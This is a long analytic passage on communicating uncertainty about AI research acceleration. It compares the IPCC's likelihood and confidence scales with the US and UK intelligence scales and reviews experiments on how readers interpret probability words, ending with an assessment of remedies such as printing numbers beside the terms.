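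The Sixth Assessment Report gives a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical paper on the two scales, describes how IPCC experts arrived at these figures. They used judgment, without a formal calculation, to combine evidence including physical understanding, modern temperature records and data from ancient climates. For example, if two independent lines of evidence each made a sensitivity below 2°C improbable, the experts treated it as more improbable still.

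The two ranges are nested, with at least 66% of the probability between 2.5 and 4°C and at least 90% between 2 and 5°C. Up to 10% therefore lies outside the wider range. The ranges alone do not show how much of that is above 5°C, where the damage would be worst. The IPCC had only medium confidence in the upper end.

### When a question gets no probability

Authors should normally have high or very high confidence in a finding before they give it a likelihood term. They can then leave out the confidence level, and an informed reader can also infer from "likely" alone that the support is strong. If their confidence is lower, they can still give a probability but should state the confidence level with it, as they did for the 5°C limit. In practice, a contested question may well end up with no probability.

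Under this rule, the question of whether AI research can become a self-sustaining loop belongs at step A, since Forethought's estimates allow for both speeding up and slowing down. For a variable that could move in either direction, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to describe the conditions or evidence for each. The OECD's scenarios do roughly this, so Hobbs and colleagues could cite the IPCC's rules to defend their decision to give no odds.

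METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026 supports a stronger statement. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size, so it fits step B, or a rough version of D. Because the evidence comes from a single evaluator and outsiders cannot fully check it, a team following the IPCC might write only that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up (medium confidence).

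METR's 2025 pilot question is a harder case. It has the form of step E, because it asks for the probability of a defined event. But the forecasters were so few, and disagreed so widely, that nobody could have had high confidence in the result. A strict author team would have written "limited evidence, low agreement" and given no probability.

That would have thrown away useful information. "Unlikely" covers both the experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. An official considering a precaution worth taking only if the probability is above one in three could have used "unlikely" to decide, but not "limited evidence, low agreement".

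The rules do allow authors to present low-confidence findings in areas of major concern if they explain why, and a threefold acceleration of AI surely qualifies. "Unlikely (low confidence)" would have been a permissible summary in August 2025, and more helpful than saying nothing. Its main weakness is that a hurried reader may remember "unlikely" and forget "low confidence". Authors can also describe how an unlikely, severe outcome might come about, but such a description, which climate scientists call a storyline, does not give the outcome's probability.

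The superforecasters' 18% is conditional on AI that outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so it calls for separate judgments about when such AI will arrive and how it would affect the pace of research. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to assess a cause and its effect separately, especially where the effect would be serious. If a team were fairly confident about the effect but had little confidence about the timing, one combined rating would hide the difference.

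### How authors use the scales

The IPCC divides its authors into three working groups. Group I covers the physical science, Group II impacts and adaptation, and Group III ways of limiting climate change. According to the IPCC, in the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007 Group I mostly used likelihood terms, Group II mixed likelihood and confidence, and Group III used only ratings of evidence and agreement. These differences partly reflect the groups' subjects, since climate models produce numbers, while studies of policy and social change often do not. The future pace of AI depends heavily on investment and regulation, so in this respect it is more like Group III's subject than the physics of warming.

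The 2010 note was meant to make the working groups' use of the terms more consistent. Afterward, usage shifted toward confidence terms almost everywhere. They made up about 79% of the calibrated terms in the summary of the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, 94% in the 2019 report on land, and 98.5% in the 2019 report on oceans and ice. A single chapter of the 2018 report had 71% of its likelihood terms and 42% of its Group I authors.

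Calibrated terms of all kinds have also become more common, rising from about four a page in the 2007 summaries to about eleven in the two summaries from 2019. But low-confidence findings, which are fairly common in the chapters, are nearly absent from the summaries. Some authors said in interviews that space is scarce and that governments ask why they should read about something the experts are unsure of. These reasons are understandable, but a policymaker who reads only the summary gets a misleading impression of how much is uncertain. On AI acceleration, governments probably need the uncertain findings most.

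The interviews also revealed more mundane problems, such as severe time pressure. Some teams added the uncertainty terms only after writing the text. Others used "likely" in its everyday sense without noticing, as in a sentence in the land report about changes in crop choice. Only 14 people took part, and just two had worked on a Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the authors who use likelihood terms most.

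Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed a larger group in 2018, during work on the Sixth Assessment Report. About 81% of the physical scientists said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, against 53% of the social scientists and 50% of the engineers. These percentages are less reliable than they look, since only 16 physical scientists answered the question and 81% of them is 13 people.

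When authors assigned confidence to combinations of evidence and agreement, the level rose more with evidence than with agreement. They were also more hesitant to assign a level when one was high and the other low. For robust evidence, 14% declined when agreement was low, compared with 3% when it was high.

The most worrying result is that authors' probability ranges often did not match the likelihood table. Kause and colleagues asked authors what range "likely" or "very unlikely" stood for when paired with a given level of confidence. For "likely" with high confidence, half of the ranges fell within the table's 66–100%, but with medium confidence only 18% did. For "very unlikely", the shares were 42% and 20%. Among the 111 respondents who identified with a single discipline, about 29% did not match the table in any of eight attempts.

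Some of these errors may have been small, since the boundaries are fuzzy and an answer of 60–80% for "likely" would count as wrong. But these people were writing the reports, and we can hardly expect readers who have never seen the table to do better. Even the paper by Kause and colleagues gives the wrong range for two terms, with 66–100% for "very likely" and 0–10% for "exceptionally unlikely".

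Medium confidence led authors to give wider ranges, with both ends closer to 50%. Under the IPCC's rules, "likely" means 66–100% whatever the confidence level, but the authors seem to have read the word as weaker because the support was weaker.

### Are confidence and likelihood separate?

Mastrandrea and colleagues state that confidence should not be read as a probability, but IPCC authors disagree about what this means. Kause and colleagues cite interviews by Janzwood in which some authors treated the two scales as interchangeable. On this view, "very high confidence" and "very likely" both express how strongly the authors believe a finding, and the choice between them depends on whether the evidence is quantitative. Other authors see a likelihood term as the output of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence as their own judgment of whether to trust that output.

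The second view is more common among IPCC authors and helps explain why there are two scales, but it fits some findings badly. For the Fourth Assessment Report, authors had several sets of model projections of warming by the 2090s and no formal procedure for combining them. They used their judgment to set a "likely" range from 40% below to 60% above the models' average. That range already reflects their doubts about the models, so adding a confidence level would partly count the same doubts twice.

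American intelligence analysts have had much the same argument. In a 2019 paper, the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, called probability and confidence "separate but not separable". In its invented example, an analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it is nonsense to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, but with low confidence. Near-certainty needs strong support, so the two scales cannot vary independently.

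The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed a more exact connection. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* explains their proposal in detail before arguing against it. An author team starts with many possible probability distributions for the quantity in question and sorts them into tiers by plausibility. It then builds a series of sets, each containing the one before:

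*L*₀ ⊂ *L*₁ ⊂ *L*₂ ⊂ …

*L*₀ contains only the most plausible distributions, *L*₁ adds the second tier, and so on. Each set corresponds to a level of confidence. To judge an outcome *x* at level *i*, the team reports the lowest and highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it:

[min *P*(*x*), max *P*(*x*)], for all *P* in *L*ᵢ

In the proposers' example, the medium-confidence set *L*₀ contains two distributions for climate sensitivity. One gives almost no chance of a value above 6°C, and the other gives just under 10%. The team can therefore write "very unlikely (medium confidence)". To claim high confidence, it would have to use the larger set *L*₁, whose range of probabilities must be at least as wide.

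The same method could work on a forecast of AI acceleration. Suppose a team finds probabilities from 8% to 20% most plausible but cannot dismiss values as low as 3% or as high as 45%. It could report 8–20% with medium confidence and 3–45% with high confidence. An official making a low-stakes, reversible decision might use the narrow range, and one making a high-stakes decision might want the wide one. The proposal turns the high-confidence rule into a choice of how wide a range to report, since a team can always gain confidence by widening the range, up to 0–100%, which is certain to be right but uninformative.

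*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* makes a good case that climate scientists could not do this. Very few studies have combined all the evidence on any climate variable into one distribution, so authors would have little to sort. Nobody has offered a principled way to rank the distributions either. Most published distributions for climate sensitivity use only part of the evidence, such as data from ancient climates, so they don't represent anyone's overall belief. A range from the lowest to the highest of these partial distributions would not be a probability range in any clear sense.

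The complaint about fragments is weaker for AI acceleration. A forecaster who gives 20% has, in principle, considered everything they know, so the number represents an overall belief. But the ranking problem is as bad or worse, because there are few past forecasts of this kind to help judge who is more plausible. The proposal also conflicts with the habits of the authors Kause and colleagues surveyed, who gave wider ranges for medium confidence than for high. The comparison is inexact, since the survey kept the likelihood term fixed while the proposal keeps the evidence fixed, but authors would still need to unlearn a habit.

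Mach and colleagues (2017) went further and proposed dropping the confidence scale. Neither proposal has changed the IPCC's rules. The IPCC kept the 2010 note for its Sixth Assessment Report so that findings would stay comparable, and does not appear to have revised it for the Seventh. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a committee wrote for workshops in February and the IPCC has not endorsed, still cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. One of the workshops was to consider how systematic reviews could strengthen assessments of uncertainty.

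A revision of the scales would now reach some authors after they had written a first draft. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of Working Group I's first draft for August 10 to October 2, and the authors met in Tanzania in November to deal with the comments, more than 4,000 of them on one chapter (Davies, 2026, *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*). The publication dates are also unsettled. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported in October that governments had failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timeline. An AI body that adopts the IPCC's scales today would therefore copy a 2010 design, including faults that IPCC authors have pointed out for years.

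### The American and British intelligence scales

Intelligence agencies have also returned to Kent's idea of a fixed table. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, requires analysts to use the terms in its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out for readers.

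| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
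| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

Neither table nests its ranges as the IPCC's does, so "likely" rules out 90% when an American analyst writes it but not when an IPCC author does. The American ranges meet at their edges, while the British ones have gaps between them, and exactly 50% falls in one of those gaps. The British table also assigns a range to "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to ban.

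The three scales treat the same probability quite differently.

| Probability | IPCC | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | In the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" |
| 20% | Unlikely | On the edge between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" | Highly unlikely |
| 70% | Likely | Likely | Likely or probable |

On the IPCC's scale, the pilot study's 8% is "very unlikely" and its 20% is "unlikely". A British analyst who rounded 8% up to 10% would call both "highly unlikely", which would hide the difference between the two groups. All three scales call 70% "likely", but the same word could mean 95% to an IPCC author and 56% to an American analyst. A probability of 40% is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. An international body on AI has readers used to each of these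 scales, so it cannot assume that any of them will correctly guess the probabilities its own terms stand for.

The UK Government says it uses words rather than numbers because a figure such as 55% would look too precise when most judgments do not rest on quantitative data. It also wants analysts to avoid sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgment without stating one. An older CIA survey supports this advice, since analysts and policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" meant but not on what "might" or "possible" meant.

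Both countries also rate confidence separately, but not in the same way as the IPCC. British analysts choose high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigor of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Volatility would be a useful criterion for AI, because a well-supported judgment about acceleration can be out of date within months. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, while IPCC authors regularly put one in brackets after the other. The rule was meant to prevent confusion, but the National Intelligence University found in 2019 that the confusion persisted and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

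### What rounding to words costs

Replacing a number with a term loses some information, and the loss can be calculated. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*m* − *o*)², where *m* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *m*)²

The first part is unavoidable because nobody can know the outcome in advance. The second part is the penalty for stating *m* instead of *q*. Suppose *q* is 70%, the authors write "likely", and a reader takes the middle of the range. With the IPCC's range, the reader infers 83% and the penalty is 0.13², or about 0.017, which adds 8% to the unavoidable 0.21. With the American range, the reader infers 67.5% and the penalty is below 0.001.

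For probabilities spread evenly across a band of width *w*, the average penalty is *w*²/12, so halving the width cuts it to a quarter. The penalty is largest for probabilities near an edge. An American analyst with an estimate of 20% can choose "very unlikely", with a midpoint of 12.5%, or "unlikely", with a midpoint of 32.5%. The second choice carries almost three times the penalty.

All this assumes that the original number contained information. Kent's "poets" doubted it, and if a forecaster's 70% is only a vague feeling that something is probable, rounding it loses no information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts to coarser categories, including ones that match the terms recommended to intelligence analysts, and accuracy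 consistently fell. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons. This is good evidence that the poets underestimated forecasters, at least in geopolitics. It is less clear whether forecasts of AI acceleration are precise enough for rounding to reduce their accuracy, because few such questions have been settled.

The Brier score also understates how much rounding matters at the low end of the scale, where the stakes may be highest. Probabilities of 0.5% and 8% both fall in the IPCC's "very unlikely" range, and reading either as 5% adds at most about 0.002 to the score. But the expected damage is 16 times as large at 8% as at 0.5%. A precaution that costs 3% of the damage it would prevent is worth buying at 8% but not at 0.5%, and an official who sees only "very unlikely" cannot tell which probability applies.

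## Testing the wording: what readers take probability words to mean

An author who follows a table of likelihood terms can still mislead readers who understand the words differently. To test how often this happens, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, about 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and moved a slider to show the probability they thought the authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

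One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table by clicking a button. Two more groups saw the dual format, which puts numbers beside the term in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". One saw the IPCC's own ranges and the other saw narrower ones.

| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the text | Median reading, dual format |
|---|---|---|---|
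| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70%. Giving numbers alongside the words reduced the share of readers' best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

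The figures for the low terms are probably too high. The IPCC's report had few suitable sentences, so Budescu and colleagues made some by swapping "likely" for "unlikely" and reversing the rest. One new sentence contained "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Three of the six sentences with low terms had such a double negative, and a reader who missed one "not" would have given a high number. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. But when Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 British participants about the terms in a simple lottery, the median for "unlikely" was 25%, well inside the IPCC's range.

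*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger test, which Budescu and his colleagues published in 2014. It covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. The test compared the IPCC's usual practice, which puts terms in the text and explains them in a table, with the dual format. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Averaged over four terms, the share of readings that matched the IPCC's meaning was about 27% with the table and 40% in the dual format. The gain was largest for the extreme terms. For "very likely", the share rose from 19% to 37%.

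The dual format helps, but even with the numbers printed in the sentence, about 60% of the answers were outside the range.

### Why answers drift toward 50%

Regressive reading is the tendency to take probability words as closer to 50% than the writers meant. A simple way to describe it is

*r* = 50 + *k*(*p* − 50)

where *p* is the intended percentage, *r* is the reader's percentage, and *k* is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 if every term sounds like 50%. Taking the middle of the IPCC's range as the intended value, the Illinois medians without numbers give a *k* of 0.8 for "very likely" (95% read as 86%) and about 0.4 for "very unlikely" (5% read as 33%).

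Some of this drift comes from people who answer 50% because they don't know. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 Americans and Canadians an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast used NATO's terms, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Among people who saw only the word, the median reading was about 50% for both terms, so the typical reader learned nothing from either word.

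About 37% of the people who saw only words answered within one point of 50%, compared with 9% in the dual format and 6% with numbers alone. About 11% of the word group answered 50% and gave no range around it. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people do not connect probability words with numbers at all. When Mandel and Irwin removed everyone who had answered about 50%, the medians moved into NATO's ranges, although readings of words were still somewhat closer to the middle than readings of numbers.

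This can make an average misleading. If 37% of readers answer 50% and everyone else correctly reads "likely" as 75%, the average is about 66%. Most readers understood the word and a large minority did not, but the average makes it look as if everyone found it a little weak.

Because the scale ends at 0% and 100%, random errors also pull the average answer toward the middle. A careless reader of "very likely" can overshoot 95% by at most five points but can undershoot it by up to 95. Medians are less sensitive to these errors, which is one reason to trust them more than averages.

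### Prior belief, base rate and severity

Readers also interpret probability words using what they know about the event, including its base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. "A chance of rain" probably suggests a higher number in London than in Cairo. *Lost in translation?* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) cites studies in which people gave the same phrase a higher probability when the base rate was higher, and others in which they did so when the outcome was very bad.

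AI acceleration has no agreed base rate, so readers will compare it with different things. Someone who thinks of the steady improvement of computer chips may start from a different probability than someone who thinks of past disappointments in AI.

The effect of severity is less settled. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, tested undergraduate science students, and Budescu and colleagues report that the students' readings also varied with the severity of the event. But Patt and Schrag worried that the IPCC's wording would lead readers to underestimate rather than overestimate. Mandel and Irwin found that it made no difference whether the forecast was about half of the civilians surviving or half dying, but this is weak evidence about severity because both versions describe the same outcome.

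A vaguely described event can also change the probability readers assign to a word. The Illinois volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a 4-meter contribution to sea level. Other differences between the sentences could explain this, but the result is another reason to define AI acceleration before attaching a probability word to it.

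### British and Chinese readers

Harris and colleagues asked 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong, China, what seven IPCC terms meant when an expert used them about an unspecified future event. They then repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan, and no participant in either study saw the IPCC's table.

In both Chinese samples, the median answer was 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely". Among the students, British answers were on average 32 points away from 50%, and Chinese answers were 20 points away. The difference was smaller in the parks, where the averages were 24 points for British readers and 19 for Chinese readers. There, the British readers' answers for "very unlikely" were further from the IPCC's meaning than the Chinese readers' answers.

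The IPCC had also mistranslated "unlikely" into Chinese, using a term that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. For these readers the error was worse than any regressive reading, because it told them there was no risk at all.

Harris and colleagues used a better translation of "unlikely" for the main comparison. The remaining gap could come from the Chinese terms the IPCC chose or from how people in the two countries talk about probability, and the study cannot separate these two explanations. Either way, the UN Panel on AI should expect the strength of its terms to change between languages. Adding numbers to the terms would help, since Budescu reports that interpretations by readers of different languages became more similar in the dual format.

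The British readers also had trouble with the terms. Only 37% of the London students put all seven in the right order, and only 20% of the readers in Hyde Park did. One woman there said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

Two phrases can convey the same odds but draw attention to different outcomes. "A small possibility" makes people think about the event happening, while "unlikely" makes them think about it not happening. Psychologists call this property directionality. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on it with 4,150 participants.

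In one of them, 481 people in the UK read either that something was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. On average, they took "unlikely" to mean 24% and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. They also had to choose a reason to complete a sentence about a possible flood. Although "unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability, 97% chose a reason against the flood after "unlikely", such as the area being far from the river, compared with only 20% after "a small possibility".

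Participants had only two reasons to choose from, so these percentages exaggerate how one-sided people's thinking is. But other tasks gave similar results. When a scientist in an imagined television discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% of participants thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility". In another task, people chose a sea-level rise from a graph to fit a phrase. For "unlikely", 60% chose a value that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

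This last result is awkward for an assessment body. Its authors may call a threefold acceleration "unlikely" because they give it a probability of 20%, while readers may take the word to mean an outcome so extreme that no serious forecast includes it.

Negative wording can also make readers misjudge a probability. ANU's *Does language impact climate scepticism?* reports that regressive reading in the 24-country study was stronger for negatively worded phrases. Michael Smithson, a co-author of the study, suggests this is because people often use negatives to soften bad news, as in calling someone "not very kind" instead of cruel. A reader may therefore suspect that "unlikely" is a polite way of describing a larger risk.

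### The errors do not all favor calm

Because of regressive reading, readers tend to underestimate the probability of acceleration when it is high and overestimate it when it is very low, often by a larger factor. A reader who takes an intended 95% as 86% underestimates the expected damage by about a tenth, whereas one who takes an intended 5% as 33% overestimates it almost sevenfold.

In the earlier example, where a precaution costs a third of the damage it would prevent, an official will buy it whether they read "very likely" as 86% or as the intended 95%. But reading "very unlikely" as 33% instead of 5% brings them close to buying it when it is not worth the money. If the precaution costs 70% of the damage, the danger lies in misreading words for high probabilities, since an official who reads 67% where 80% was meant will turn down a measure that was worth buying.

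Directionality complicates this at the low end. The same official may take "unlikely" to mean 33%, which is too high, and still spend the meeting listing reasons why the event won't happen. The high estimate encourages precaution, but the wording leads people to dismiss the risk. No experiment described here shows which effect is stronger in a real decision.

The evidence on worry is mixed as well. In an experiment with 802 people, Juanchich and colleagues found no significant difference in concern between "unlikely" and "a small probability" of 3°C of warming. In a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". One participant in the first experiment explained the null result by saying that the negative phrasing of "unlikely" could itself cause alarm, because it suggested that somebody was denying how serious the event was.

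Probability words are therefore likely to make a high probability of AI acceleration sound smaller, but their net effect on a low probability is uncertain.

### Understanding or opinion?

All these experiments ask people for a number, which may reflect what they believe as well as how they understand the words. A reader who thinks climate scientists exaggerate might see "very likely" and answer 60%, even when asked what the authors meant. That reader would be disagreeing with the scientists, and changing the wording would be unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

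Studies by Harris and colleagues suggest that readers' opinions don't fully explain regressive reading. Their participants saw the terms with no event attached, so they had nothing to have an opinion about, but they still read the terms regressively. Budescu and colleagues also found no consistent link between their volunteers' readings and their attitudes to climate change.

Misread words don't explain all of the errors. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, some people read only that there was a "60% - 90%" or "10% - 40%" chance, and 31% of them still gave a best estimate outside the range. They may have been inattentive, given their own opinion, or misunderstood the task. Among people who read only words, 60% gave an estimate outside the range. If any format would produce an error rate of about 31%, words account for only about half of the errors in the word group.

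The same caution applies to the 24-country study. Most of the 60% who missed in the dual format had the right range in front of them, so ignorance of the term's meaning cannot alone explain their errors. The tests are also strict, because an answer of 88% for "very likely" counts as an error just as 40% does. A good way to separate understanding from opinion would be to ask readers both what the authors meant and what they themselves believe.

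The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups had similar opinions and were presumably about equally careless. The difference between formats, 40% correct with words and 69% with numbers, is therefore good evidence about the wording, even though neither figure is a clean measure of understanding.

### Do words change decisions?

Bodenberger and Thommes tested this with real money by showing 200 people in the UK a series of lottery tickets, each worth 200 pence if it won. The chance of winning was shown as a number to 51 people and as an IPCC term to the other 149. Each person named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket, and a computer then made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than that price. People do best under this rule by naming what the ticket is worth to them, because their price affects whether they sell but not how much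 they receive.

| Chance shown as | Expected value of the ticket | Average price, number | Average price, word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, or "exceptionally unlikely" | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25%, or "unlikely" | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50%, or "about as likely as not" | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75%, or "likely" | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99%, or "virtually certain" | 198p | 173p | 163p |

When the probability was 50% or higher, people who saw words asked for lower prices than people who saw numbers. These raw differences are only weakly significant, but when Bodenberger and Thommes gave weight only to readers who had translated the word about as intended, prices were still 14 pence lower for "about as likely as not" and 23 pence lower for "likely". They attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the exact odds. A reader who guesses that "likely" means 75% may still be unsure, and so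 may value it less than a stated 75%.

This result may not apply to warnings. The tickets offered a gain, and someone who dislikes ambiguity values an uncertain gain less. With a possible loss, the same dislike might lead people to pay more for protection, which the experiment did not test. The group that saw numbers was also small.

The top row of the table may be the most important for rare disasters. People wanted about 75 pence for a ticket worth 2 pence, whether they saw "1%" or "exceptionally unlikely". Seeing the exact probability did not make them treat it as small.

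Juanchich and colleagues describe a study closer to a real warning, in which people played a computer game about landslides. Players were less likely to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told there was "a small probability" of one. This suggests that directionality can change what people do about a threat, though the players faced no real danger.

None of these experiments tested the officials for whom assessments are written, and Juanchich and colleagues say that policymakers still need testing. Officials might do somewhat better than the people tested, but probably not much better. In Mandel and Irwin's study, people who were more comfortable with numbers agreed more with NATO's table, but the correlation was only about 0.2, so a more numerate audience would probably still make many of the same errors. Kause and colleagues found that even the IPCC's own authors often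 gave ranges that did not match the IPCC's table.

### Numbers and trust

Experts sometimes avoid numbers because they fear that admitting uncertainty so openly will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found little support for this. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a statistic about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a range, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

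On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. Trust in the writers was almost the same with a range as without one, and fell slightly with the vague sentence. Across four pooled experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. In a later test with 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

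These statistics described the present, but the results seem similar for forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about a COVID-19 statistic and found the same pattern, with smaller effects. They also gave some of 2,309 UK participants a projection of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source.

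This is reassuring for a body that wants to publish ranges, but it doesn't show that "likely" damages trust. The vague sentence in these studies gave no idea of how uncertain the figure was, whereas a likelihood term gives at least a rough one. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) offers a closer comparison. It looked at how credible forecasters seem after the outcome is known. Forecasters who had given an event a low probability seemed more credible with numbers if it happened and with words if it didn't. For high probabilities, the format made no difference.

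Giving a number can therefore help an assessment body that calls acceleration improbable and turns out to be wrong. "We said 15%" is easier to defend than "we said unlikely" because it reminds people that the body had considered the event possible.

### Readers of AI risk statements

Several 2026 works on how people understand statements about AI risk provide only indirect evidence about likelihood terms. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how people inside and outside AI labs differ in their understanding of "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. Inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can express enormous uncertainty, but people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm, as they would if an aircraft maker gave those odds for its next plane.

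This is a journalist's observation in Axios, not a survey result. If it is right, the two groups agree about the number but disagree about what kind of judgment it is. A confidence term would help, since an outsider who reads "10% (low confidence)" can see that the figure does not come from anything like crash statistics. It would not make a 10% risk acceptable, and the outsiders may already have understood how serious that risk is.

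Audiences may also start with very different beliefs from the experts'. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University on the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers was 5%.

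The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the questions differed slightly, so the gap is weak evidence about the public in general. Some of the answers near 50% may also have meant "don't know", as in Mandel and Irwin's experiment. But a reader who starts at 50% and sees an expert body call the outcome "very unlikely" has to change their mind, distrust the body, or assume it means something stronger than it wrote.

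People can also mistake the strength of the evidence for the size of a risk. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites the alarm in 2015 when the World Health Organization's cancer agency put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category indicates whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the chance. Readers could make the same mistake by taking a finding of "high confidence" that AI can speed up AI research to mean that the speed-up will be large.

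In Fortune (2026), a researcher describes a study that compared the percentages people and language models assign to words such as "maybe", "probably" and "almost certain", and found that the models often did not match people. An official who asks a chatbot to summarize an assessment might therefore get a summary in which "likely" no longer means the range given in the assessment's table. Printing the numbers in the same sentence as the word would make such a change easier to notice.

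### What each remedy achieves

The experiments allow a rough comparison of the remedies, although they measured success in different ways.

| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give readers the table | Ranges that fit the IPCC's meaning, Illinois | 13% | 19% |
| Dual format instead of a table | Readings that match the IPCC's meaning, 24 countries | 27% | 40% |
| Dual format instead of words | Best estimates in NATO's range | 40% | 69% |
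| Numbers alone instead of words | Best estimates in NATO's range | 40% | 69% |
| Redraw the table to fit ordinary usage | Readings that match the table, UK and Australia | 26% | About 40% |
| "A small probability" instead of "unlikely" | Readers who focus on the event happening | 34% | 75% |

A table at the front of a report helps readers little by itself. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, only about half of the people whose forecast used only words chose to look at NATO's table again before answering. Those who looked gave better answers, but still did worse than people who had the numbers in the sentence.

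The dual format is an improvement with almost no drawback. The gain looks larger with NATO's terms than with the IPCC's, partly because NATO's ranges for "likely" and "unlikely" are each 30 points wide, while the IPCC's range for "very likely" covers only 10, and readers' estimates are more likely to fall within a wide range. Budescu and colleagues also recommend narrower ranges where the evidence allows, so that one finding might be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". Their Illinois readers narrowed their own ranges in response.

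Numbers alone did as well as the dual format, so if accuracy is the only aim, there is no clear reason to keep the word. There may still be practical reasons, since some readers prefer words and some authors will not sign an assessment that gives only numbers.

Redrawing the table is more questionable. Budescu argues that the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower and more extreme than ordinary usage, and proposes boundaries based on that usage. This would reduce misunderstanding, but partly because more readers' interpretations fall within a wider range, and wider ranges give a decision-maker less information. A body that needs to distinguish 2% from 15% would still have to print the numbers.

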